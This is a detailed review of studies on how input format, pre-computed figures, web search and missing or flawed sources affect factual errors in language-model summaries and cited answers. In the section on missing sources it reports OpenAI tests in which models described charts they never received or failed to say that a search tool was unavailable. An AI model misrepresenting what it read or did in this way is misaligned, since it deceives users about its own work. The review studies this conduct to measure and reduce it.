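Sundararajan, Sripada and Reiter (2025), in *Input Matters*, tested large language models on a longer record, the play-by-play log. It lists every shot, foul and rebound in order, with more than 450 entries per game. They chose 30 NBA games from December 2024 and January 2025, ranging from close finishes to heavy defeats. The two models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, came out before that season, so they could not have memorised the results. Each model summarised every game from three versions of its log, for a total of 180 summaries:

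- The unstructured version kept the original descriptions, such as "L. James makes 3-pt jump shot from 25 ft", with the running score as a pair of numbers.
- The row version was a table with one row per play and separate columns for details such as the player, the action, the distance and each team's score.
- The JSON version put these details into nested fields and repeated the labels for every play.

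In the prompt, the researchers asked for a 450-word report on the four most significant moments of each quarter, with the scores at the end of each quarter, and told the models not to calculate players' total points. The researchers marked 3,312 errors by hand. The table's last two columns give the average rates as errors per 400-word summary.

| Input | Length in tokens | Llama, errors per 100 words | Qwen, errors per 100 words | Llama, errors in 400 words | Qwen, errors in 400 words |
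|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstructured | 13,000 | 7.05 | 6.04 | 28 | 24 |
| Rows | 28,000 | 3.20 | 2.92 | 13 | 12 |
| JSON | 70,000–80,000 | 2.17 | 2.14 | 9 | 9 |

Using JSON instead of the unstructured log reduced the error rate by 69% for Llama and 65% for Qwen. Each model's worst summary from JSON had a lower error rate than its best summary from the unstructured log. But a typical 400-word summary from JSON still contained about nine errors, and the best of the 180 summaries had about one per 100 words.

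Across the three formats, Llama made 1.82 number errors per 100 words and Qwen 0.93. Llama also wrote more numbers, about 8 to 12 per quarter compared with Qwen's 5 or 6, so it had more chances to get them wrong. Name errors were less frequent, at 0.66 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen. Both models often described plays wrongly, for example by calling a jump shot a layup or saying that a basket tied the game when it didn't. Llama made 1.35 of these errors per 100 words and Qwen 1.25.

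The researchers also counted subjective phrases such as "pivotal moment" as errors, which seems harsh because the prompt asked for an engaging report that explained why each moment mattered. These phrases made up 7% of Llama's errors and 16% of Qwen's, so not all of the nine errors in a JSON summary are false specifics, though most probably are.

### One overtime period

Sundararajan and colleagues include several accounts of the same overtime in a game between the Los Angeles Lakers and the Atlanta Hawks. According to the log, Anthony Davis made two free throws with 2:56 left. The first tied the game at 123 and the second put the Lakers ahead. Trae Young then scored for the Hawks, and LeBron James made a three-pointer to give the Lakers a 127–125 lead.

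Given the unstructured log, Llama wrote that James hit "a pair of three-pointers" and that Davis added "a dunk and a layup" to tie the game at 130–129. James actually made one three-pointer, and Davis tied the game at 123–123 with a free throw. A score of 130–129 is not a tie, so it contradicts the rest of Llama's sentence, whereas invented details usually fit the text around them.

The summary also gave James and Davis a combined 63 points, when they had scored 77. It gave Young and Bogdanovic a combined 61, but the second player should have been De'Andre Hunter, and the correct total was 75. The false tie score is a copying error, because the log includes the score after every basket. The totals are calculation errors, because the log contains no player totals and the model would have had to add up dozens of entries. It attempted this even though the prompt included an instruction not to.

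Llama described the same overtime from the JSON log without an error. It reported a layup by Onyeka Okongwu for 121–119, James's three-pointer for 127–125, and a three-pointer by Young for 134–132 with eight seconds left. Each of these scores is in a field of the log, so Llama only had to copy them. Qwen's account from the row version got the scores right but not all of the plays. It said Davis tied the game with two free throws, though the first had already tied it, and it called a jump shot by Young a layup. It also credited James with a double-double instead of a triple-double, which a reader can only work out by counting.

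Llama also miscalculated in its summary of another game, reporting a 10–0 run by the Houston Rockets during a stretch in which the teams scored 6 and 7 points. Sundararajan and colleagues note that Llama often attempted such calculations.

Some copying errors favoured well-known names. Both models credited James with baskets that his less famous teammate Knecht had scored. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025) cites a similar experiment in medicine, in which researchers altered a drug dose in the prompt and a model sometimes "corrected" it to a different value. In both cases, the models seem to have replaced details they were given with more familiar ones.

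### What changed between the formats

All three versions contained the record, so the experiment compares formats and cannot show how much the record itself helps.

The three versions differed in more than layout, because the unstructured log gave players' initials and surnames while the structured versions gave their full names. In one summary of an unstructured log, Qwen replaced Cam Whitmore with Christian Wood and Fred VanVleet with Frank Ntilikina. Neither Wood nor Ntilikina played in the NBA that season. Wood shares Whitmore's initials and Ntilikina shares VanVleet's first initial, so Qwen may have expanded the initials from its parametric memory. Using full names in the unstructured log might have prevented such errors without JSON, but the researchers did not test this.

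The structured versions also split each play into separate facts. A program had already converted "makes 3-pt jump shot from 25 ft" into a successful shot, a value of three points, and a distance of 25 feet. The models therefore had less to interpret, which may explain some of the improvement over the unstructured log.

Rows and JSON contained largely the same facts, so the comparison between them is cleaner. JSON had 32% fewer errors than rows for Llama and 27% fewer for Qwen, even though it was more than twice as long. Longer prompts usually make information harder to find, so JSON's repeated labels may have helped. In a long table, a score can be 20,000 tokens away from its heading, while in JSON the label is right beside it. Having the label nearby could help the attention heads that copy from the context find the right value, but nobody has looked inside the models to check.

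The annotation is weaker because one author marked all 180 summaries and a second annotator marked only nine. They agreed on 80% of the errors overall, including 96% of the number errors but only 31% of the subjective phrases. An author who expected structured data to do better might judge its summaries more leniently. This could affect the smaller gap between rows and JSON but is unlikely to explain the threefold difference between JSON and unstructured text, especially since wrong numbers were among the most common errors.

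### The 80% figure

Sundararajan and colleagues report that the input format accounts for over 80% of the variance in error rates. The figure is a statistic called partial eta-squared:

η² = SS_format / (SS_format + SS_residual)

SS_format and SS_residual are sums of squared differences. SS_format measures how far the average error rates of the three formats are from the overall average, and SS_residual measures how far individual summaries are from the average for their own model and format. The published averages and standard deviations give about 645 for SS_format and 148 for SS_residual, so SS_format / (SS_format + SS_residual) is 645/793, or about 0.81.

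This means that knowing the format of each of the 180 summaries would help a great deal in predicting which had high error rates. It does not mean that the format caused 80% of the errors or that a better format would remove them. The 80% figure also depends on which formats the researchers chose, and it falls to about 27% without the unstructured summaries. Little apart from the format varied, because the two models were of similar size and the summaries all covered the same kind of event. The figure would probably be lower in a study that included much weaker and much stronger models.

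### Repairing tables

An earlier study by the same group, *Improving Factual Accuracy of Neural Table-to-Text Output by Addressing Input Problems* (Sundararajan, Sripada and Reiter, 2024), changed the data more directly. It used Wikipedia tables about elections from the ToTTo dataset. The models received only selected cells from each table and wrote a short description of them. The researchers repaired by hand the inputs behind 210 faulty outputs from two versions of T5, an older Google model, and ran the models again. Factual errors fell from 134 to 51 for the smaller T5 and from 95 to 41 for the larger one. On 40 of the most difficult inputs, they fell from 50 to 24 for Llama 2 7B and from 45 to 11 for Llama 2 13B.

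Some repairs supplied missing data. In one case, Llama 2 13B received Eleanor Holmes Norton's name and her opponent's 7.54% share of the vote, but not the 90% with which Norton won her election. The model wrote that Norton had won with 7.54% and invented 22.38% for her opponent. The model got both figures right once the researchers added the missing cells.

Other repairs made existing data easier to read. One cell listed four Senate candidates from Alaska with their parties and percentages. The smaller T5 wrote from it that Dan Sullivan had defeated Mark Begich by 45.8% to 3.7%, which were the figures for the second and third candidates. The correct result was 48.0% to 45.8%. The researchers gave each candidate a separate row, with columns for party and percentage, and removed the minor candidates so that the model had fewer figures to confuse. The error then disappeared.

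The published totals combine these two kinds of repair, so they do not show how much layout alone matters. Sundararajan and colleagues also chose inputs on which T5 had failed, and almost any change to such inputs would probably have fixed some errors. This affects the Llama results less, because the inputs were selected for T5's mistakes. A comparison with harmless changes, such as reordering the columns, would have shown how much of the improvement was due to the repairs.

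Repairing the inputs did not solve every problem. Joseph Haslet lost two elections for governor, but his name was in the table's title, and all four models still wrote that he had won. Llama 2 7B added five unsupported statements both before and after the repairs, although it was prompted to use only the table. The repaired inputs also led to more omissions, with the number of Llama 2 13B's outputs that left out information but contained no errors rising from four to eight out of 40.

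### The same facts in different layouts

*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) isolated the effect of layout by giving newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the same facts in different formats. A program generated 8,780 fictional star systems, guilds and creatures and wrote out their attributes as prose, tables, Markdown lists (a simple markup with headings and bullet points) and the same lists without markup. The models then answered questions about single facts, such as the name of a system's star, from up to 512,000 tokens of this material.

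Up to about 64,000 tokens, all five models answered at least 98% of these questions correctly in every format. Format mattered only at greater lengths, and no format was consistently best. At 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 38% with the plain lists and 82 to 87% with the other formats. At 512,000 tokens, Sonnet 5 did best with the plain lists, scoring 87%, compared with 67% for Markdown and prose. The models invented no answers to the 5,760 questions about facts missing from the text. But near the limits of their context, they also declined many questions they could have answered, so some of their abstentions on the missing facts may have been indiscriminate.

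These results suggest that JSON brackets and table borders do little to help a current model copy a single fact from an input as long as a basketball log. The gap in the NBA study may therefore come more from full names and separated fields than from layout. But the NBA study used older models, and writing a summary requires finding dozens of facts, ordering them and often doing calculations with them. Nobody has repeated the NBA experiment with current models and identical content in every format.

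Results with medical data are similar. Many hospitals store records in FHIR, a standard based on nested JSON and numeric codes. In *Serialisation Strategy Matters*, Pator (2026) gave language models the medication histories of 200 simulated patients in four formats and asked for a list of the drugs each patient was currently taking. A perfect score was 1, and both wrong drugs and omissions lowered it. Mistral 7B scored 0.72 with raw JSON and 0.91 with plain sentences. Pator reports that the ranking reversed for Llama 3.3 70B, which scored 0.996 with JSON and 0.985 with sentences.

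The reversal is weaker than it sounds, because the larger model produced perfect lists for 197 patients with sentences and 196 with JSON. Its other three answers with sentences were in a format that the scoring program could not read. Small models did better with sentences because Pator's program put current drugs first, under a heading that marked them as current, and so had already done most of the sorting that the task required.

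The working models left out current drugs more often than they listed wrong ones, and the smaller models had particular trouble with patients who took more than about seven to ten drugs. A check for invented drugs alone would miss these omissions. In another medical test, *Pandemic-Potential Viruses are a Blind Spot for Frontier Open-Source LLMs* reports that rewriting coded patient data as sentences did not change the models' performance. The prompt also defined the codes, so the models could interpret the JSON without the rewriting.

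JSON did worse than Markdown in a benchmark of longer reports. In *T2R-bench*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025) had 25 models write reports from 457 industrial tables and compared formats for three of the models. On a 100-point scale, Markdown scored 1.2 to 4.6 points higher than JSON. However, the score averages numerical accuracy with coverage and writing quality, so the gap may not come from wrong numbers. Some of the tables were also very large, and the researchers cut off any that exceeded a model's context. JSON probably lost more of the data because it repeats its labels and so takes up more space. The NBA logs fitted into the context even as JSON.

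File type can also matter for documents. *Not as Sweet by Another Name* (2026) reports that changing the format reduced the accuracy of some document-processing systems by up to 56%, and that the worst format varied by system. Together, these experiments don't support a general rule such as "use JSON". Complete data, unambiguous names and one fact per field seem safer, though the tests that support them changed several things at once.

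### Looking up figures and working them out

Results often differ more between copying and calculation than between formats. *T2R-bench* gives an example of each error from DeepSeek-R1, which added a column of prices incorrectly and took a sales figure from the wrong table. The model had the highest numerical accuracy of the 25 tested, at 53.5 out of 100. It scored 74.6 on single tables, but no model scored above 29.4 on the largest tables.

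In finance, *FAITH* (2025) separates figures that a model can look up from three kinds that it has to calculate: comparisons of one item across periods, such as growth over a year; combinations of two items, such as a gross margin; and combinations of more than two. According to *FinVerBench* (2026), the best models in that test got 95.6% of the lookups right and almost none of the calculations with several variables. A test of lookups alone would therefore be a poor measure of the accuracy of a financial summary that contains margins and growth rates.

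Models can make calculation errors even on small tables. In *Large language models are poor clinical administrators*, Klang, Sorin and colleagues (2026) gave nine models tables of 5 to 25 rows from a New York hospital system's emergency visit records and asked them to count the visits that met a set of conditions. GPT-4o was right 49.4% of the time when it answered directly and 77.4% when it reasoned step by step. Even with reasoning, its accuracy fell from about 95% on the smallest tables to below 60% on the largest. Adding rows reduced accuracy more than adding columns.

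Adding up a player's points from an NBA log is a similar task on a much larger scale, since the log has more than 450 rows. This may be why Llama's summaries got so many totals and scoring runs wrong. The models in the hospital study date from 2024 and early 2025, so current models would probably make fewer errors.

Klang and colleagues also had the models write short programs to do the counting, then ran them. GPT-4o's results were nearly perfect, though this test had only 50 questions per model. A program can count accurately even in a long table, but only if it runs. Llama 3.3 70B failed to return its program in the required form 98% of the time, although it had answered 85.8% of the same kind of question correctly by reasoning.

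### Programs that calculate before the model writes

Developers can also write the program themselves and give the model only the results. *Think Fast, Talk Smart* (Cheng, Han and Sun, 2026) tested this with 280 nights of sleep data from 20 people. The program compared each night's measurements with the person's average, chose which measurement to report and checked which explanations the data supported. A language model then turned the results into a short message. The researchers tested six models and measured how many of the numbers in the messages disagreed with the source data or had no support in it.

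| Who does the work | Wrong or unsupported numbers, average of six models |
|---|---|
| Program does all the analysis, model writes | 0.7% |
| Model also prepares the notes for the writing step | 4.8% |
| Model also makes the comparisons | 16.9% |
| Model does everything, with worked examples | 23.8% |
| Model does everything, without examples | 24.5% |

In the second and third rows, the model did only the named task and the program did the rest. In one message, a model wrote that the user had slept for 5 hours 47 minutes, "down 1h 38m from your average". It had copied the night's sleep correctly, but the average was 6 hours 56 minutes, so the difference was 1 hour 9 minutes. A larger model did not solve the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most expensive of the six, got 0.4% of its numbers wrong when the program made the comparisons and 17.6% when the model made them.

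The 4.8% error rate in the second row mostly reflects copying mistakes, since the program had already calculated everything. A model only had to put the results in a different form before the final message, but the error rate still rose roughly sevenfold. Each time a model rewrites numbers, it has another chance to change them.

The design favours the program in one respect, because Cheng and colleagues checked the messages against a bank of facts from their own system, so a correct calculation missing from the bank could count as unsupported. They also work for Eight Sleep, which makes sleep-tracking products. The messages are much shorter than a match report. Still, replacing only the comparison step greatly increased errors, which is good evidence that calculation was a major source of them.

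Other systems divide the work in the same way, with less evidence that it helps. *Automated Summarization of Financial News Using Large Language Models and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes work from autumn 2023 in which a program calculated share-price changes and put them into sentences for a GPT model to summarise. The summaries for six companies contained no invented figures, but the study did not compare them with summaries written from raw data. In *EpiNarrate* (2026), a program calculates minimums, maximums and averages from projections of an epidemic. The model must show how it arrived at each point before writing it, so that a reader can trace every number to a row of the data.

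### Choosing which numbers to report

A summary can mislead by leaving out a number, even if every number it includes is correct. *Provenance Before Prose* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in reports on brain scans and clinical trials, using statistics that a program had already calculated. In one system, a language model chose which results to report and a fixed template inserted the numbers. The template kept the wording from changing any number, but only 61.1% of the numerical content stayed the same across repeated runs on the same results.

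They then had a program choose the results as well, and set the direction of each effect and how strongly the report could state it, so the model wrote only the connecting text. This raised agreement between runs by 37.4 percentage points for the brain scans and 20.5 points for the trials. High agreement doesn't show that the reports were accurate, since a system that gave the same wrong number every time would score perfectly. The researchers therefore had people check some of the reports without knowing which system had produced them, and their checks broadly supported the new method.

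In one example, a comparison of obese and normal-weight people found differences in 10,041 connections between brain regions, but only 8 remained after the analysis adjusted for body mass index. A report that gave only the first number would contain no copying or calculation error, but it would lead readers to the wrong conclusion. In the new system, the program always inserts both numbers and bars the model from describing an independent effect of obesity.

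## The same model with and without source documents

The basketball experiments always gave the models the record and compared different formats of it. To measure what a model gains from having a source at all, most recent studies switch web search on and off. This test is less controlled than supplying the record itself, because a model with search may open the wrong page, read only part of the right one, or not search at all.

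### Checking the citations

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) ran this comparison on conversations about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. The conversations began with 950 opening questions. In one, the model has to decide whether a witness may testify that a mechanic on trial for assault said, the night before the alleged assault, that he was going to visit his mother 1,000 miles away. Another language model then wrote two follow-up questions, so each conversation had three turns. Every question came with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

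For the first three subjects, the scoring works as follows:

1. A language model extracts the claims that come with a citation, and the researchers sample up to five from each answer.
2. A program searches the web for evidence on each claim. It opens whole pages and PDFs, where older scoring programs saw only search snippets, and keeps the most relevant passages.
3. GPT-5-mini judges from those passages whether the cited work exists as described and whether it supports the claim.

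A claim counts as a hallucination if it fails either check, and the hallucination rate is the share of checked claims that fail. In one example, a model cited the right paper for its claim that SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions, covers "time-sensitive knowledge". But the paper requires answers that do not change over time, so the claim failed the second check.

A true statement fails this measure if it cites the wrong source, and a false statement with no citation isn't counted, so the measure differs from both factuality and faithfulness to a supplied document. Programming answers rarely cite anything, so for those the judge checks for commands that install, import or call something that doesn't exist, and counts the responses that contain at least one.

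| Hallucination rate | Law | Research papers | Medical guidelines | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| with web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| with web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

Search halved the average rate for Opus 4.5 and cut it by 29% for GPT-5.2. Search helped GPT-5.2 more than reasoning did, since the same model without reasoning averaged 58.8%. The rates are high partly because the questions are meant to be hard. For example, half of the research questions come from papers with only 5 to 30 citations.

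With search, the rate rose in two cases, for GPT-5.2 on law and for Opus on programming. Both increases are small enough to be chance, which could easily account for a difference of up to 3.4 percentage points in the legal rates (about 1,500 claims per model) and about 5 points in programming (600 responses). Search brought no measurable benefit in these two cases, but there is no good evidence that it did harm. GPT-5.2's legal rate changed more when the researchers varied how long it reasoned, from 28.8% at the low setting to 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. The rules of evidence in the mechanic's case appear in many textbooks, so a search may add little to what a model already has in memory, though Opus improved by 12 points on the same set of questions.

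### Real papers, unsupported claims

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also report how often each of the two checks failed. A claim can fail both, but subtracting the citation failures from the total number of failed claims leaves those that cite a real work correctly but attribute to it something it doesn't support.

| Research questions | Citation wrong or invented | Citation right, claim unsupported | Total |
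|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| with web search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
| with web search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |

Search removed most of the bad citations from both models. The figures without search are similar to one that Human Progress quotes from the researcher Akari Asai, who found that GPT-5 without internet access got 39% of its citations wrong. But search barely changed how often GPT-5.2 misreported a real paper, which it still did in nearly half of its claims. All of its improvement on these questions came from citing papers that exist.

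The researchers attribute this to many papers being available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from their search results. A model that cannot open a paper can confirm its title and perhaps read its abstract, but it must recall or guess the details. Opus cited encyclopaedias and similar pages much more often than GPT-5.2, which more often cited the papers themselves. Some of Opus's advantage may therefore come from choosing sources it could open rather than from reading sources more carefully.

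The comparison holds the model and the opening question fixed, but little else. The follow-up questions depend on the earlier answers, and a model with search may make different claims from one without. The judge also checks claims by searching the web, so it can probably confirm a true claim taken from an open page more easily than one recalled from a book. That would exaggerate the benefit of search. Two postgraduates checked by hand more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. The judge agreed with them 97% of the time on whether the citation was right and 87.9% on whether the source supported the claim. Errors on about one claim in eight are too few to explain Opus's drop from 84.0% to 29.6%, but they matter for smaller gaps.

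Errors in the citation tasks became more common in later turns. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer appeared again later in the conversation, which resembles how false details snowball within a single answer. Errors in the programming tasks became less common, apparently because the requests narrowed from building something to fixing a particular function, which left the model less to invent.

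### Browsing on and off at OpenAI

Developers publish their own comparisons in system cards, which describe tests of a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes tests of GPT-5 Thinking, the model's reasoning version, with browsing on and off. The prompts came from two public sets. LongFact contains requests for detailed answers about broad concepts or particular things such as people and places, and FActScore contains requests for biographies of notable people. An older OpenAI model, o3, listed the factual claims in each answer and checked them with a browser. The test measures factuality, because it counts a claim as a hallucination if o3 marked it as false.

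The rates below come from two OpenAI charts, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. The last two columns show the change in absolute and relative terms.

| GPT-5 Thinking | Browsing off | Browsing on | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.4 points | 36% |
| LongFact, particular things | 1.4% | 0.8% | 0.6 points | 43% |
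| FActScore, biographies | 3.7% | 1.0% | 2.7 points | 73% |

In the biographies, the model made about 37 errors per 1,000 claims from memory and 10 with browsing. Browsing removed nearly three quarters of the errors, but this changed fewer than 3 claims in 100. In *HalluHard*, search reduced Opus 4.5's error rate by a smaller proportion, 50%, but by 29.8 percentage points, eleven times as much as browsing did in the biographies. The relative reduction is useful for comparing methods, but a reader who wants to know how many errors to expect needs the absolute rates.

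Small error rates per claim also add up over a long text. If a biography makes 50 claims and each has the same independent chance of being false, a 3.7% error rate gives an 85% chance of at least one error, and a 1.0% rate gives about 40%. Errors tend to cluster, so the true shares would be lower, but many biographies would still contain a mistake even with browsing on.

The benefit is larger for short questions about obscure facts. On SimpleQA without web access, GPT-5 Thinking answered 55% correctly and 40% wrongly, and left the rest unanswered. Fan and colleagues cite an accuracy of 95.1% for the same model with web search. At most 4.9% of those answers were wrong, so errors fell by at least 35 percentage points. The two results come from separate tests, and the questions and answers are public, so a search could find the answer key. Still, a gain this large fits the theory about facts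 that follow no pattern.

Models make more errors in ordinary use than on the public test sets. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* covers prompts chosen to represent real conversations. GPT-5 Thinking got 4.5% of claims wrong, and 4.8% of its answers contained at least one major error. For o3, the figures were 12.7% and 22.0%. In the LongFact and FActScore tests with browsing, 1.0% or less of GPT-5 Thinking's claims were wrong. The production test had no condition without browsing, so it shows progress between models but not how much the sources helped. The automated grader agreed with human checkers on only 75% of claims, although OpenAI reviewed the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more errors than the humans.

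For GPT-5.2, OpenAI again used prompts resembling real conversations and concluded that the model did about as well as its predecessors or slightly better. *GPT‑5.2* (2025), a blog post relaying Mashable's account of the results, gives average rates of 10.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, 12.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 16.8% for GPT-5 Thinking. It gives a lower rate for GPT-5.2 with browsing.

The hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. It measures whether the new model makes any error and whether it repeats the flagged one. Astra did substantially better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on both measures. The section does not compare results with browsing on and off. OpenAI warns that the test conversations are unusually prone to error, so the rates do not describe normal use. Choosing cases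 where earlier models failed may also make a newer model look better than it is, because some of those failures were chance errors that would not recur. Fortune (2026) reported a more general complaint from two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, that the card does not always explain properly how OpenAI ran its tests.

### Legal research tools

Lawyers can buy tools that search case law before answering, and some sellers advertised theirs as free of hallucinated citations. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested such claims in *Hallucination-Free?*. They put just over 200 legal questions to Lexis+ AI, two Thomson Reuters tools, and GPT-4 with no legal database. They registered the questions and method in advance and graded the answers by hand. An answer counted as a hallucination if it stated something false or cited a source that did not support it.

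GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research on 33%, and Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI on 17% each. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately, while Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60%. Among complete answers, more than two in five from Ask Practical Law AI were hallucinations, compared with about one in five from Lexis+ AI. One of the questions with a false premise assumed that Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had dissented in *Obergefell*, the Supreme Court's decision on same-sex marriage. Ask Practical Law AI accepted the premise and added further false information.

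The study was meant to show that products with retrieval still made many errors, and it does. It is weaker evidence of how much retrieval helps, because the products differed from GPT-4 in more than the database. The sellers chose their own models, instructions and search methods, and the researchers could not switch the search off.

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which upper-level law students completed six legal tasks with Vincent AI, which retrieves legal sources, with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, which had no such retrieval, or with no AI. Both tools improved the quality of the work and raised productivity significantly in five of the six tasks, by about 38 to 115% with Vincent and 34 to 140% with o1-preview. Students using o1-preview produced deeper analysis but also some hallucinations. Those using Vincent produced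 about as many hallucinations as students working without AI.

Random assignment rules out more careful students having chosen the retrieval tool. But it can't separate the effect of retrieval from the other differences between Vincent and o1-preview, and the outcome also depends on how the students used each tool. A linked judgment is easier to check than an unlinked assertion, so some of Vincent's advantage may have come from students catching its mistakes. That hardly matters for a law firm, but it does for anyone who plans to use the output without having a person check it.

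Both studies used products from 2024. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis have since added agents that run several searches before they answer, and newer models have replaced GPT-4 and o1-preview, so the percentages are out of date. *HalluHard* took most of its legal questions from Magesh and colleagues' set, and about a third of the cited claims from GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 still failed, even with web search. That rate counts single claims while the older one counts whole answers, so comparing them doesn't show whether the tools have improved. The newer models also searched the open web instead of a legal database, which would have given them the judgments.

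### When the source is missing

A user may ask about an attachment that failed to upload, or a search tool may return an error. In both cases the question assumes a source, and the model has to detect that it is missing. OpenAI tested this by removing all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers. The older o3 gave what OpenAI classed as a deceptive response 87% of the time, and GPT-5 Thinking did so 9% of the time. When OpenAI broke the browsing tools that a task required, the rates were 61% for o3 and 11% for GPT-5 Thinking.

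OpenAI calls a response deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions, for example by describing a chart that the model never received. "Deceptive" implies an intention that the test can't establish. In these cases, the model invents a specific detail and presents it as something it read in a document. This is worse than an ordinary guess because the user believes that the model has looked at the document.

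The improvement came from training aimed at these failures, which OpenAI had noticed in earlier models. During training, OpenAI disabled tools, made them return error codes, and deleted important content from users' requests, then rewarded GPT-5 Thinking for admitting that it could not do the task. The improvement is strong evidence that training can teach a model to report a missing source, but weaker evidence about other kinds of missing information, because the tests closely resemble the training. On AbstentionBench, a public set of questions that are underspecified, ill-posed or unanswerable, GPT-5 Thinking abstained on only 53% of the questions where it should have, compared with 44% for o3. It is much harder for a model to detect that a question lacks one necessary detail than to detect that an image is missing.

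OpenAI reports a similar test for GPT-6 Astra, in which the model gets a task that would normally need a search while the search tool is unavailable. The model fails if it doesn't mention in its final message that search was unavailable. With both models at maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as Astra. The ratio doesn't show how common the failure is, since rates of 50% and 5% would give the same ratio as 1% and 0.1%. OpenAI ran the test without the standard instructions that its products include to prevent such omissions, so the failure should be less common in those products.

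A supplied document can also lack the figure the user wants. Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench*, updated in August 2026, tests models with questions about a metric that the target document doesn't contain, with the material placed at the beginning, middle and end of a long context. GPT-5.5 scored 98.1% over 204 questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 81.4%. Claude Fable 5 scored 100%, but it ran as an agent, so its result isn't directly comparable. These scores show how well models avoid inventing a figure. A buyer would also need to know how often they find a figure that is there, because a model that declined every question would score perfectly on questions like these.

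### When the source is incomplete

Search often returns a passage that is on the right subject but doesn't answer the question. Joren, Zhang and colleagues at Google and two universities studied these cases in *Sufficient Context* (2024). They call a context sufficient if it contains all the information needed for a definitive answer. If the question is when a novelist's second book came out, a passage about the novelist's life that never gives the date is insufficient, even if it closely matches the wording of the question.

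This definition lets researchers separate cases where the model misread the documents from cases where the search failed and the model should have abstained. A single accuracy figure combines the two. The larger models in the study, which included Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, did well with sufficient context but often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining when the context was insufficient. Smaller models often made errors or abstained even when the context was sufficient.

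A passage with too little information to answer the question could be worse than no passage. Google's Gemma model answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no context and 66.1% wrongly with insufficient context. Some of this gap may arise because questions for which a search finds no adequate passage are probably harder. Yet in the same study, adding context made models less likely to abstain in general. A page full of related names and dates makes a specific answer more probable at the next token and supplies plausible candidates.

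Fan and colleagues found a similar pattern when models answered from memory. They wrote 350 short questions, some about artworks and papers that do not exist and others about real but obscure ones, such as paintings in local galleries. Models mostly declined to answer questions about the invented items and hallucinated more often about the obscure ones. The researchers suggest that a real but rare name appears in the training data enough to encourage an answer but too little to make it correct. Partial information, whether in memory or in the context, seems to be riskier than none.

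Joren and colleagues used this finding to decide when a model should answer. They combined a rating of whether the context was sufficient with the model's confidence, and let the model abstain when the combination predicted an error. Among the questions the models answered, the share of correct answers rose by 2 to 10%. Abstaining whenever the context is insufficient would be a poor rule, because models sometimes fill the gap from memory and answer correctly.

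### When the source is wrong

Researchers test how models handle a false record by altering one figure in a document and asking about it. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) did this with more than 1,200 questions on subjects including drug doses and Olympic records. They first asked six models each question without a document, then asked again with a text in which they had changed the answer by a small or large amount. By comparing each model's answer from memory with its answer from the text, they could tell when a document had made the model worse.

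When a document gave a false answer, the models adopted it over their own correct one more than 60% of the time. They did so less often when the false value was further from the truth, and more often when they had been less confident in their own answer. Both tendencies are reasonable when a model can't check any other source, but they also make it most likely to repeat small errors. A model may reject a dose ten times the usual amount and rely on its memory instead, but it probably won't reject one that is 20% too high. With private records, such as a patient's blood pressure this morning, a model has no memory of the correct value, so it can catch only absurd ones.

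A model that resists false documents will also resist some true ones. If a patient really is on an unusual dose, a model that replaces it with the standard one turns a correct record into a false summary. The two cases look alike to the model because in both, its memory conflicts with the document. The experiments on attention heads showed that small changes to the prompt can change which of the two the model follows. Rejecting an altered figure improves a model's score for factuality but lowers its score for faithfulness. The most helpful response for a user is usually to report the document's figure and mention that it looks unusual, but neither score gives credit for the warning.

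### Why a cited error is more persuasive

An invented reference is fairly easy to expose because anyone can look for the work and fail to find it. This is how courts have caught lawyers citing invented cases. Retrieval removes most of these errors, but those that remain come with a working link to a real document on the right subject.

On the research questions in *HalluHard*, a quick check that each cited work exists and matches its description would have caught a smaller share of unsupported claims when the models could search. For GPT-5.2, the share was 37% without search (28.1 out of 75.3) and 12% with it (6.4 out of 52.6). For Opus 4.5, it fell from 46% to 24%. To find the rest, a reader would have to open the source and compare it with the claim, which took two postgraduates about ten hours for some 120 claims from academic papers.

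Greater trust in the answers with search is partly justified, though. When Opus's citation was correct, the source failed to support the claim 74% of the time without search and 24% of the time with it. For GPT-5.2, the rate fell only from 66% to 49%.

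## What benchmarks and leaderboards measure

GPT-5's published hallucination rates range from about 1% to 81%. OpenAI measured about 1% in biographies that the model wrote with browsing on. Vectara, a company that sells tools for retrieval systems, classed more than 10% of the model's summaries as hallucinated. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) failed about 30% of the model's answers about supplied documents. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) reported 81% for short questions with no source.

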